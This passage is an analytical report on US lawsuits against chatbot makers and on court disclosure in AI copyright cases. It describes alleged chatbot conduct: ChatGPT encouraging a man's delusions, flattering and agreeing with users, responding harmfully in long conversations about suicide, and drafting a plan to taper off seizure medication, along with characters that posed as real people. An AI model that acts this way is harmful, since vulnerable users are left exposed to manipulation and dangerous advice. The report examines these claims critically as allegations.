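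noyb's eleven complaints about Meta's AI training have been waiting since June 2024. If Article 88bis becomes law before the authorities decide them, it will strengthen Meta's case for any later training. The authorities would then have the same excuse for leaving the complaints alone as they had with the 101 transfer complaints.

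## What have lawsuits against chatbot makers in the United States shown and changed?

In the United States, most people who believe a chatbot harmed them or a relative have gone to court, not to a regulator. Since October 2024 they have sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, and OpenAI. Their lawsuits have made public what chatbots wrote to particular users, in far more detail than the European complaints did. But courts have decided very little about whether the companies are to blame.

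### The claims and the defences

Most of the suits rely on product liability, the law that makes companies pay for injuries from defective products. In a strict liability claim for defective design, the claimant must prove that the design was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. California courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. In a claim for failure to warn, the claimant argues that the company did not tell users about a danger it knew or could have known about.

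Claimants usually add a claim of negligence, which means that the company owed people a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused harm. Many also allege deceptive trade practices, such as presenting a chatbot to consumers as safer or more human than it is.

The companies reply that a chatbot is a service, not a product, so product liability law does not apply. They also argue that its output is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Some invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for content that others provide. That defence looks weaker for chatbots than for social media, because a chatbot composes its own answers, but courts have hardly tested it. Companies also argue that the chatbot did not cause the harm, or that the user broke the rules for using it.

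The arguments about services and speech matter most for oversight, because the case can end before discovery if a judge accepts them at the start. Arguments about causation and misuse usually depend on the evidence, so they tend to come later.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI's developer in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide that February. She alleges that he became addicted to the app within a couple of months and fell in love with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media for his problems.

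Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The two had worked at Google on an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, which Google refused to release to the public in 2021, citing its safety policies. They left to start Character.AI, and Google rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. In her ruling of 21 May 2025 (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025), she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as a judge must when deciding such a request. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage".

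The defendants had compared Character.AI to video games and social media, both of which have First Amendment protection. Conway thought the defendants had not explained what the chatbot had in common with either. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Conway also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person is still making an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to a language model.

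Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) later reported that Conway had rejected the free speech argument. She had rejected it only as a reason to end the case early. MLex, a legal news service, explained that the company could still make its case with evidence.

Conway let Garcia sue under product liability over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human habits like stuttering, but not over the ideas the characters expressed. Conway also let the claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices go ahead, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Google had to stay in the case because its researchers had allegedly warned about the risks of the technology behind Character.AI.

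The law professor Eric Goldman called the ruling "extremely dangerous" for the AI industry in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argued that strings of words are speech by definition, and that a court can only question who the speaker is. He also thought an app's defects can't be separated from its expression, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does.

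His first argument is strong, and Conway might eventually have accepted it. The second is right about some features but not others. A character's claim to be a real person is both a design choice and a set of words, whereas an age check restricts who can use the app, whatever the characters write. Goldman thought that the First Amendment ruled out compulsory age checks too. But a month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites, so the First Amendment does not rule them out in every case.

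The parties settled before an appeals court could rule on these questions. A company has no automatic right to appeal when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, according to the free speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. A court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed the settlement, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

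The settlement's terms were not available, so outsiders don't know how much the companies paid or whether they promised to change anything. No jury decided whether the app contributed to Sewell's death, and the public never saw an account of what Google knew that had been tested in court. A few days later, Character.AI and the law centre that represented the families issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on safety. The settlement may well have been the best result for the families, but it was a poor one for anyone else who wants to know whether the allegations were true.

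### Raine v. OpenAI

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The family already had records of those conversations, so some of the most important evidence became public without discovery.

According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times (Fortune, 2025). The second number is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would include any replies that urged him to call a suicide helpline. The Raines' more serious allegation, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, is that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, some with more than 90% confidence. If so, OpenAI had a system that could recognise the danger but did not use it to stop the conversations.

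The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025. *News Alert* (2025), a summary from their side, gives figures for Adam's use of ChatGPT. In January he had a few dozen chats a day, of which 1.6% contained self-harm language. By April he had 300 a day, of which 17% did. Chats with self-harm language therefore rose from less than one a day to about fifty. The summary describes a tenfold increase, which is the rise in the percentage alone.

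Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *TIME* that the Raines' amended complaint also accuses OpenAI of deliberately weakening its safety rules. The Raines cite the company's published guidelines for model behavior, now called the Model Spec. OpenAI originally instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, the company instructed ChatGPT not to "change or quit the conversation" and not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025, the Raines say, OpenAI replaced that prohibition with an instruction to "take care in risky situations".

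Anyone can check the wording, since OpenAI published it, but the motive for the change is harder to establish. The Raines say OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged, but it might have changed the rule for safety reasons, because refusing to talk can leave a suicidal person feeling abandoned. It is also unclear whether the new wording caused the rise in Adam's use after February, since a teenager in a worsening crisis might have turned to ChatGPT more anyway. Internal messages and test results could help to answer both questions, but they are likely to come out only through discovery.

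OpenAI denies responsibility. Its lawyers say that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot that people in his life had not responded to his cries for help, according to Claims Journal (2025). The company also blames his "misuse" of ChatGPT, citing terms that require parental consent for teenagers and prohibit using it for self-harm. It also invokes Section 230, as Lawler (2025) reported in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*.

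Both sides' accounts of the chats may be accurate, since ChatGPT could have recommended a helpline a hundred times and still given harmful replies at other times. According to TechYes, OpenAI says the excerpts in the original complaint need more context, which it gave the court under seal. The public therefore has the family's selection of the chats and a few details from OpenAI's selection.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Earlier testing on short exchanges could easily have missed this problem. The acknowledgment supports the family's description of how ChatGPT could fail, but it does not establish that the weakness caused Adam's death.

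### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI. One concerned Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide. His parents blame changes that OpenAI made to ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Other claimants say that ChatGPT caused or worsened delusions. They object that it remembers personal details, imitates empathy and tends to agree with users.

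The lawyers asked for one judge to handle these cases together with the Raines'. California courts can coordinate similar suits so that judges do not repeat each other's work or issue contradictory rulings. Judge Stephen Murphy agreed on 3 February 2026, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), and included four newer cases, for a total of twelve. The proceeding is called JCCP 5431.

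OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, the claimant in another of the twelve cases, opposed it. Murphy's order paused all the cases until a coordination judge took over, and barred discovery motions and further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. The Raines had sued more than two months before the November claimants, so they probably had the most to lose from waiting.

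The number of coordinated cases under Judge Ethan Schulman has since grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. As of early December 2026, more than fifteen months after the Raines sued, there seems to have been no ruling on that argument and no first trial date announced.

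In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had pointed to a related case in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Seeborg decided only that the two cases could run in parallel, and did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable.

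The allegations now go beyond suicide and delusions. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say ChatGPT wrote their daughter a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

### When a user threatens someone else

On 9 April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI anonymously over an ex-boyfriend who was allegedly stalking her. Her *Complaint* (2026) describes him as a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur in a severe mental health crisis. She says GPT-4o encouraged his delusion that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and told him his work threatened a trillion-dollar industry. She also alleges that OpenAI had flagged his account as dangerous and then restored it.

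The following week, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. That was eight days after she sued. European data protection authorities have taken longer than that to pass a ChatGPT complaint to one another. The judge could act quickly because the plaintiff was asking for urgent protection from one person, not for a ruling on ChatGPT's design.

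OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Her lawyer, Jay Edelson, says the company had refused to act for months. OpenAI may mean only that it had not heard about the danger to her, even if its systems had flagged the man for something else. Its records should show which version is right. The logs went to her lawyers, not to the public, and they contain the man's private conversations, though he is not a party to any agreement to share them. Copyright suits raise the same privacy problem for millions of users.

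Families of victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, similarly accuse OpenAI of failing to act on the shooter's conversations about violence, and of failing again after the shooter opened a second account. According to the families' law firm, Edelson PC (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman apologised the week before the first of these suits. The suits therefore did not reveal that failure.

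In further suits filed in September, the families allege that officials responsible for public relations overrode a recommendation from OpenAI's safety team to refer the account to the authorities, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. If the suits reach discovery, the families' lawyers could ask for the messages between the two teams, which no access request or study of the chatbot would reveal.

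A court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it had no such duty and could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A broad duty might prevent some attacks. It would also push companies to report many users who write about violence but would never commit any, leaving the police with far more false alarms to sort through.

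### The states and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight suits shared lawyers and long identical passages. The suits are therefore better understood as a shared legal strategy than as eight independent judgments about OpenAI.

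The states mainly accuse OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT, especially to parents, as safe when it was not. They allege, for example, that ChatGPT encouraged violence and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. They also say that OpenAI rated its app as suitable for children of 12 or 13, and broke a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research. A second set of claims concerns the collection of children's data. Iowa adds a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

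A state that sues over misleading advertising avoids some of the problems that the families face. It does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service also matters less, because the claim concerns what the company told customers about it. The state must still show that the safety claims were misleading, and a company can argue that words like "safe" and "reliable" are too vague to be false.

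The states' complaints have probably made little new information public, because so far they have relied heavily on OpenAI's own admissions, whistleblowers and earlier incidents. Like the families, the states could learn more in discovery. They may also be less willing than a family to settle privately, since they answer to voters and can seek penalties and court orders that apply to all of a company's customers in the state.

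The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Advocacy groups have complained to it about chatbots since March 2023, when the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked it to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of its GPT models. That July, *The Washington Post* reported that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI about data security and false statements about people. The FTC brought no case against the company in the next two years.

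Later complaints focused on emotional dependence. The Tech Justice Law Project and other groups complained about the companion app Replika in January 2025. In June, the Consumer Federation of America and its allies complained about characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that posed as therapists. In September, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, particularly for children.

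In the order, the FTC requested information and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The order came three months after the complaint about therapists, but also about two weeks after the Raines sued and a month after Reuters reported that Meta's rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Unlike a European data protection authority, the FTC does not have to decide a complaint or tell the complainant what happened to it, so its reasons for acting are hard to trace.

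### Did the lawsuits change the products?

Chatbot companies made many changes in the months around the first suits.

| Date | Lawsuits and official action | Changes to chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| By August 2024 | | Character.AI's app no longer has a 12+ age rating |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | |
| May 2025 | Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI releases GPT-5, then promises better safeguards for long conversations |
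| September 2025 | The FTC questions seven companies | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots | Character.AI announces an end to back-and-forth chats for under-18s |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI; New York's law on AI companions takes effect | Character.AI's ban takes effect |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle five cases; California's law takes effect | |
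| February 2026 | A California court coordinates twelve cases | OpenAI later announces alerts to a person the user chooses |
| June to October 2026 | Nine states sue OpenAI | |

Some changes came before the lawsuits, so the lawsuits did not cause them. Character.AI's age rating changed before Garcia sued, although her son's death might have prompted the change. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the Raines sued, and said the new model was less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree with users) and less likely to encourage emotional reliance.

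The evidence that the Raines' lawsuit influenced parental controls is stronger, because it rests on what the family requested as well as on the dates. They had asked for age verification, parental consent and controls, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI announced parental controls within days and introduced them about a month later. The company may already have been working on them, but the suit probably made them more urgent.

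OpenAI does not seem to have met the family's request about ending conversations. In April 2026 Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended his son's conversations about suicide nor alerted anyone. Parental controls would have helped only if his parents had set them up. His father said, "We were not worried," and controls that depend on parents knowing about a danger will not protect children whose parents are unaware of it.

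Character.AI's ban on back-and-forth chats for minors went further because it removed the app's main feature for them. The ban came a year after Garcia sued, when the company also faced other lawsuits, questions from the FTC and new state laws. Senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before Character.AI's announcement. Garcia's suit may have contributed to all of this pressure, but the dates don't show how much it mattered on its own.

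Lawsuits can also contribute to new laws. California's law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, remind children to take breaks, and tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise. It also lets people sue over violations and will require companies to report on crisis referrals. A state senator introduced the bill three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia campaigned for it. Unlike a private settlement, the law applies to companies that nobody has sued.

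Meta is a rough comparison, because it responded without facing a lawsuit like the Raines'. After the Reuters report in August 2025, it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers, and in October it announced its own parental controls. Bad publicity can therefore be enough to make a company announce changes, at least while politicians are paying attention. But lawsuits were an important source of that publicity, and the chat logs gave reporters much more detail than a general warning would have.

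### What a few dozen tragedies can show

Thirty-three coordinated cases are very few for ChatGPT, which OpenAI said had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Some of those users will die by suicide even if the chatbot has no effect on the risk or lowers it. A Pew survey that Duffy cites found that nearly a third of US teenagers use chatbots daily, so many teenagers who die will have used one recently.

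The number of lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots cause harm, or whether they do more harm than good. Lawyers choose the cases with the strongest evidence, and families can sue only if they find the conversations. Someone whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a helpline has no reason to sue.

Both sides have sometimes claimed more than the evidence supports. In their petition to coordinate the cases, the claimants' lawyers wrote that consumers were at risk "at an industrial scale", but eight cases are too few to show that. *News Alert* says Altman "admitted" that an estimated 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. He was making a rough calculation in an interview. About 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week, and he assumed that about a tenth of them use ChatGPT. The estimate assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else,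 so it can't be used to measure ChatGPT's effect.

OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals to help has a similar weakness, because it does not show what ChatGPT wrote the rest of the time or whether the referrals helped Adam.

However, a lawsuit can succeed without showing how often a product causes harm. The Raines, for example, have to show that a defect in ChatGPT contributed to their son's death. A single well-documented conversation can also reveal a fault present for all users, such as safeguards that weaken as a chat gets longer. Engineers can then test for that fault without waiting for more deaths.

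To find out how common the harm is, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different chatbots, or the same chatbot before and after a change in its safeguards. OpenAI holds much of the data for the second comparison, including its records of flagged conversations. The claimants in San Francisco could request those records in discovery, but a settlement or a sealing order could keep the results from the public.

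## What does court disclosure reveal about AI training data, and what does it cost users?

Copyright owners have seen far more of AI companies' internal records than the families suing over chatbots have. Authors and newspapers began suing in 2023, and several of their cases have gone through discovery. Their lawyers asked which books and articles the companies had copied and how the companies got them, and some of the answers are now public. The newspapers' lawyers also demanded the conversations of millions of ChatGPT users who were not involved in the dispute.

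### How evidence becomes public

A company must start preserving evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if it would normally delete the material. In discovery, the other side's lawyers send written requests for documents and question employees under oath. If the company refuses a request, the lawyers can ask the judge to order it to comply. If the company destroys evidence or defies an order, the judge may impose sanctions, such as barring it from using related evidence in its defence.

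Almost none of what the parties disclose to each other is public at first. A protective order usually lets each side mark documents as confidential and forbids the other to use them outside the case. Documents enter the court's records only when someone files them, typically to support a motion, and the company can still ask the judge to seal them or black out passages. US law presumes that court records are open, so the company has to give a reason, and judges expect a stronger one for documents that could affect the outcome. Informative documents therefore tend to become public late, often when the parties ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

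Staff at a European data protection authority owe a duty of professional secrecy when they search a company's records. The complainant learns the outcome but sees only as much of the file as the law and the authority allow. In discovery, the opposing party reads the records itself and has a strong financial reason to keep looking.

### Meta's pirated books

A group of authors sued Meta in 2023 (Kadrey v. Meta). Meta's paper on its first Llama model had already disclosed that the model was trained on Books3, a collection of pirated books. But outsiders did not know that Meta had also used Library Genesis (LibGen), a much larger pirate library, or who had approved its use.

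In filings unredacted in January 2025, authors suing Meta alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had approved training AI on pirated books, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025). They cited an internal memo that described LibGen as a dataset Meta knew to be pirated, and said an employee had admitted removing copyright information from the files. Emails released the following month showed that Meta had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes from several pirate libraries, on top of an earlier 80.6 terabytes from LibGen, according to the plaintiffs' filing, which the blog beSpacific quotes from Ars Technica.

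Despite these documents, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in June 2025 that Meta's training was fair use, which is copying that US law allows without permission. The authors had given him too little evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. His ruling applied only to the thirteen authors who had sued and did not require Meta to change Llama. It left open whether Meta had unlawfully shared pirated books while downloading them.

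The case may have had more effect on later lawsuits. Chhabria suggested that authors with better evidence of market harm could win, and the records made public in Kadrey included some useful evidence. Publishers Weekly reported that Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, but the talks stalled in spring 2023 and Zuckerberg then approved the unlicensed copies. The authors suing OpenAI now quote Chhabria and argue at length that AI-written books are taking over their market.

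### Anthropic's two libraries

In August 2024 Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic. Discovery showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them as a permanent library, whether or not it trained on them. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. Outsiders seem not to have known about either collection.

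The public learned about Anthropic's bought and pirated books from Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 2025, which drew on internal messages and testimony. Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but had no right to build a library from pirated ones. Copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so a trial over the pirated copies could have been ruinous. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several appeals have followed.

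The settlement doesn't require Anthropic to change its models. Some class members wanted it to delete models or credit its sources, but the court overruled their objections because Alsup had narrowed the case to the downloading. The main change in Anthropic's conduct came before the authors sued. According to Alsup's ruling, the company had grown wary of pirated books for legal reasons, and in February 2024 it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project to find another source. Earlier lawsuits against other AI companies may have contributed to that caution.

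### What OpenAI called "Books1" and "Books2"

When OpenAI described its GPT-3 model in 2020, it listed two training sets called "Books1" and "Books2" without explaining where the books came from. People suspected piracy for years. *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed by authors suing OpenAI, says the company called these sets "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" internally and changed the names for publication. It also says an employee first downloaded books from LibGen in late 2018. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI does not dispute copying their books but argues that this was fair use.

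*Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that in other messages Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called AI products "largely substitutive" and an "existential threat" to publishers. But OpenAI says publicly that its models do not substitute for the works they learn from. Short quotations from a longer exchange can mislead, and one lawyer called the documents damaging but not a complete game-changer.

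The judge, Sidney Stein, had not ruled on fair use by mid-November 2026. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides had asked him to decide without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November.

### The fight over ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other newspapers also want to show that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. The best evidence of how often this happens is in users' conversations.

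In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The order covered free accounts and most paid ones, but exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version and business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data, as the programmer Simon Willison explained on his blog. Most of the exempted users had an employer or university that had negotiated better terms. OpenAI (2025) objected that the order threatened its users' privacy. The duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended that September.

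The newspapers then asked to read some of the conversations, initially 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, but later proposed searching it and handing over only conversations that matched the claimants' works, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen. OpenAI (2025) argued in November that at most 0.006% of the sample, or 1,200 conversations, could be relevant.

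Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs. They dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025). Stein upheld her order in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He accepted that users had a privacy interest, but reasoned that they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phone calls the police secretly record. He also thought users were sufficiently protected because the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI stores, the company had removed identifying details, and a protective order limited who could read the logs.

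The judges also held that conversations without any copied text could be relevant, because they help show whether ChatGPT's use of the articles is fair. OpenAI's own argument now supports this, although the company had called almost all of the sample irrelevant. In September 2026, it told the court that it had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, according to PPC Land (2026). It needs the whole sample to show that copying is rare.

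The figure also depends on which conversations OpenAI kept. On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). That brought the total she had ordered to 108 million. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that OpenAI had only recently discovered these conversations. Copying may have been more common before the filter, so the rate in the first sample could understate copying in ChatGPT's early months.

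In July the newspapers accused OpenAI of deleting conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In its motion for sanctions, The New York Times (2026) asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations. These accusations come from one side, and the court does not seem to have ruled on them. But the dispute shows a weakness of discovery, which is that claimants depend on the company to preserve and find the evidence against it.

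### What removing names leaves exposed

OpenAI says it removed or masked names and other private information before giving the newspapers access, and that its controls keep them from copying or printing irrelevant conversations. Masking works best on details with a standard form, such as email addresses and phone numbers. A conversation in which someone describes a rare illness, a dispute with a small employer and the street where they grew up is much harder to disguise, because those details together will often identify the person even if none would alone.

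In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries, the same as the number of chats in the OpenAI order, with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon used one set of queries to find the woman who had typed them. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) cited the law professor Paul Ohm's 2010 article on the failure of anonymisation. The blog post *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* makes the same criticism, calling both the de-identification and the protective order "nonsense".

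That understates the protection the court's order provides. Anyone with an internet connection could get AOL's data, while lawyers who tried to identify a ChatGPT user would risk punishment by the court. There could still be a data breach, a careless expert or a sensitive conversation that ends up in a public filing. These risks are probably small for any one user, but 108 million conversations will include some that could ruin someone's life if exposed. OpenAI's users also had no practical way to object, because few could have known whether their conversations were in the sample.

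OpenAI's own choices created part of the risk. *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) reports that Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, told Bloomberg Law that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much data. This is a fair criticism of how long OpenAI keeps ordinary conversations, but not of its keeping deleted ones, which Wang ordered it to save.

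A court could reduce users' exposure without giving up the evidence. For instance, an independent expert could search the full sample on OpenAI's computers, count the copied passages, and give the lawyers only the matches and a random selection of the rest. Both sides would have to trust the expert's search method, which may be difficult when they disagree about what counts as copying.

### Who gets to see the evidence

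Most of what the lawyers have learned is still secret. In the public version of the authors' brief, redactions hide the number of books OpenAI took from LibGen, the name of what appears to be a second pirate source, and much of what employees wrote about the downloads. Researchers cannot check OpenAI's count of 24 reproductions because they cannot read the conversations. Regulators may not be able to see the evidence either. Ireland's data protection authority has received complaints about ChatGPT, but the newspapers' lawyers cannot simply send it what they found about the training data.

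A settlement can make the secrecy last. Documents that were never filed in court usually stay with the lawyers, who often have to return or destroy them when the case ends. The terms may be secret too, as they were when Character.AI and Google settled with Megan Garcia. Class action settlements are more open because a judge has to approve them and class members can object in open court. That is why anyone can read what Anthropic agreed to pay. But people may still be poorly informed. A lawyer for four objectors asked the court to reopen the period for leaving the class because key documents had only recently appeared on the settlement website, Courthouse News reported.

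Very few people can use discovery, also because it is expensive and lawyers will usually pay for it in advance only if they expect large damages. Copyright law makes this possible by setting damages for each work, so half a million books can produce a billion-dollar claim. Someone whom ChatGPT has falsely described has no similar formula. Even publishers can fail to reach discovery. In November 2024 a judge dismissed claims by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, which accused OpenAI of removing copyright information from their articles, because the sites had not shown any specific harm. As a result, the public knows much more about where AI companies got their books than about how they handle personal data in training sets.

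### Keeping more of it in view

Judges could start by allowing fewer redactions. A company may have good reason to hide how it builds its current models, but the number of books it took from a pirate site in 2018 is hardly a trade secret. Chhabria similarly thought one of Meta's requests was meant to avoid bad publicity.

Settlements could also require companies to publish documents. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviews nearly 100 past remedies and recommends that the company pay for an independent public archive of the documents relevant to a case. Its main precedent is the 1998 tobacco settlements, which made cigarette manufacturers disclose internal documents. The University of California, San Francisco now hosts these documents, and researchers have used them in hundreds of publications. Settlements with the e-cigarette company JUUL and with opioid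 companies created similar archives. An AI archive would have to exclude users' conversations, or it would turn a limited privacy risk into a public release like AOL's 2006 release of users' search logs.

An archive shows what a company has already done. To follow what it does next, Chapman and colleagues propose a monitor who answers to the court and can inspect records, interview employees and supervise audits. They admit that monitors of US police departments have had uneven results, and that companies' compliance reports can become formulaic. The states' settlement with Meta over young users of Facebook and Instagram may soon provide a relevant test. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design* notes that important decisions about how to carry out and evaluate the settlement's protections are still to come.

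Tech Justice Law, which helped write the remedies paper, also represents families suing chatbot companies, so it has an interest in stronger remedies. But its lawyers have to follow their clients' wishes, and few families will want to spend years fighting for a public archive. That makes such terms more likely in cases that states bring.

Chapman and colleagues also say that discovery can discourage research on harm. Lawyers use companies' internal research as evidence against them, so some companies have stopped doing it. The paper therefore recommends that courts require companies to keep measuring harm. One method would exempt a group of users from design changes for at least a year, so that the company could compare them with everyone else. For chatbots, this might show whether a new safeguard helps people in distress, but only if the court also requires the company to share the results.

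## How well do complaints track real problems?

Regulators rarely have measurements of harm like these, so they often treat complaints as a rough guide to where the problems are. Complaints are unreliable for this purpose because many people who are harmed never complain, and many complaints are about things the regulator can't act on. Chatbots have recently added many misdirected complaints, but they also seem to help people who would have struggled to write a complaint themselves.

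### From harm to report

Someone who suffers harm has to notice it, trace it to its cause and then go to the trouble of filing a report. The expected number of reports is therefore:

reports = people harmed × chance of noticing × chance of tracing the cause × chance of filing

Each chance applies only to the people who completed the previous step.

Two invented cases show how a smaller problem can produce more complaints. In the first, a shopping app charges 1,000 customers twice. Of these, 90% notice, 90% of those who notice know that the app is to blame, and 10% of those file a report, which makes 81 reports. In the second, a faulty AI system that screens job applications wrongly rejects 100,000 people. Only 1% suspect that anything went wrong, 10% of those trace the rejection to the software, and 10% of those report it, which makes 10 reports. A regulator that set priorities by the number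 of reports would start with the app, although the screening system harmed a hundred times as many people.

A simpler form would not correct this. If it doubled the chance of filing in both cases, the regulator would get 162 reports about the app and 20 about the screening system. But suppose the employer had to tell applicants that software had rejected them, and why. If half of them then noticed the error and half of those traced it to the software, the regulator would get 2,500 reports about the screening system.

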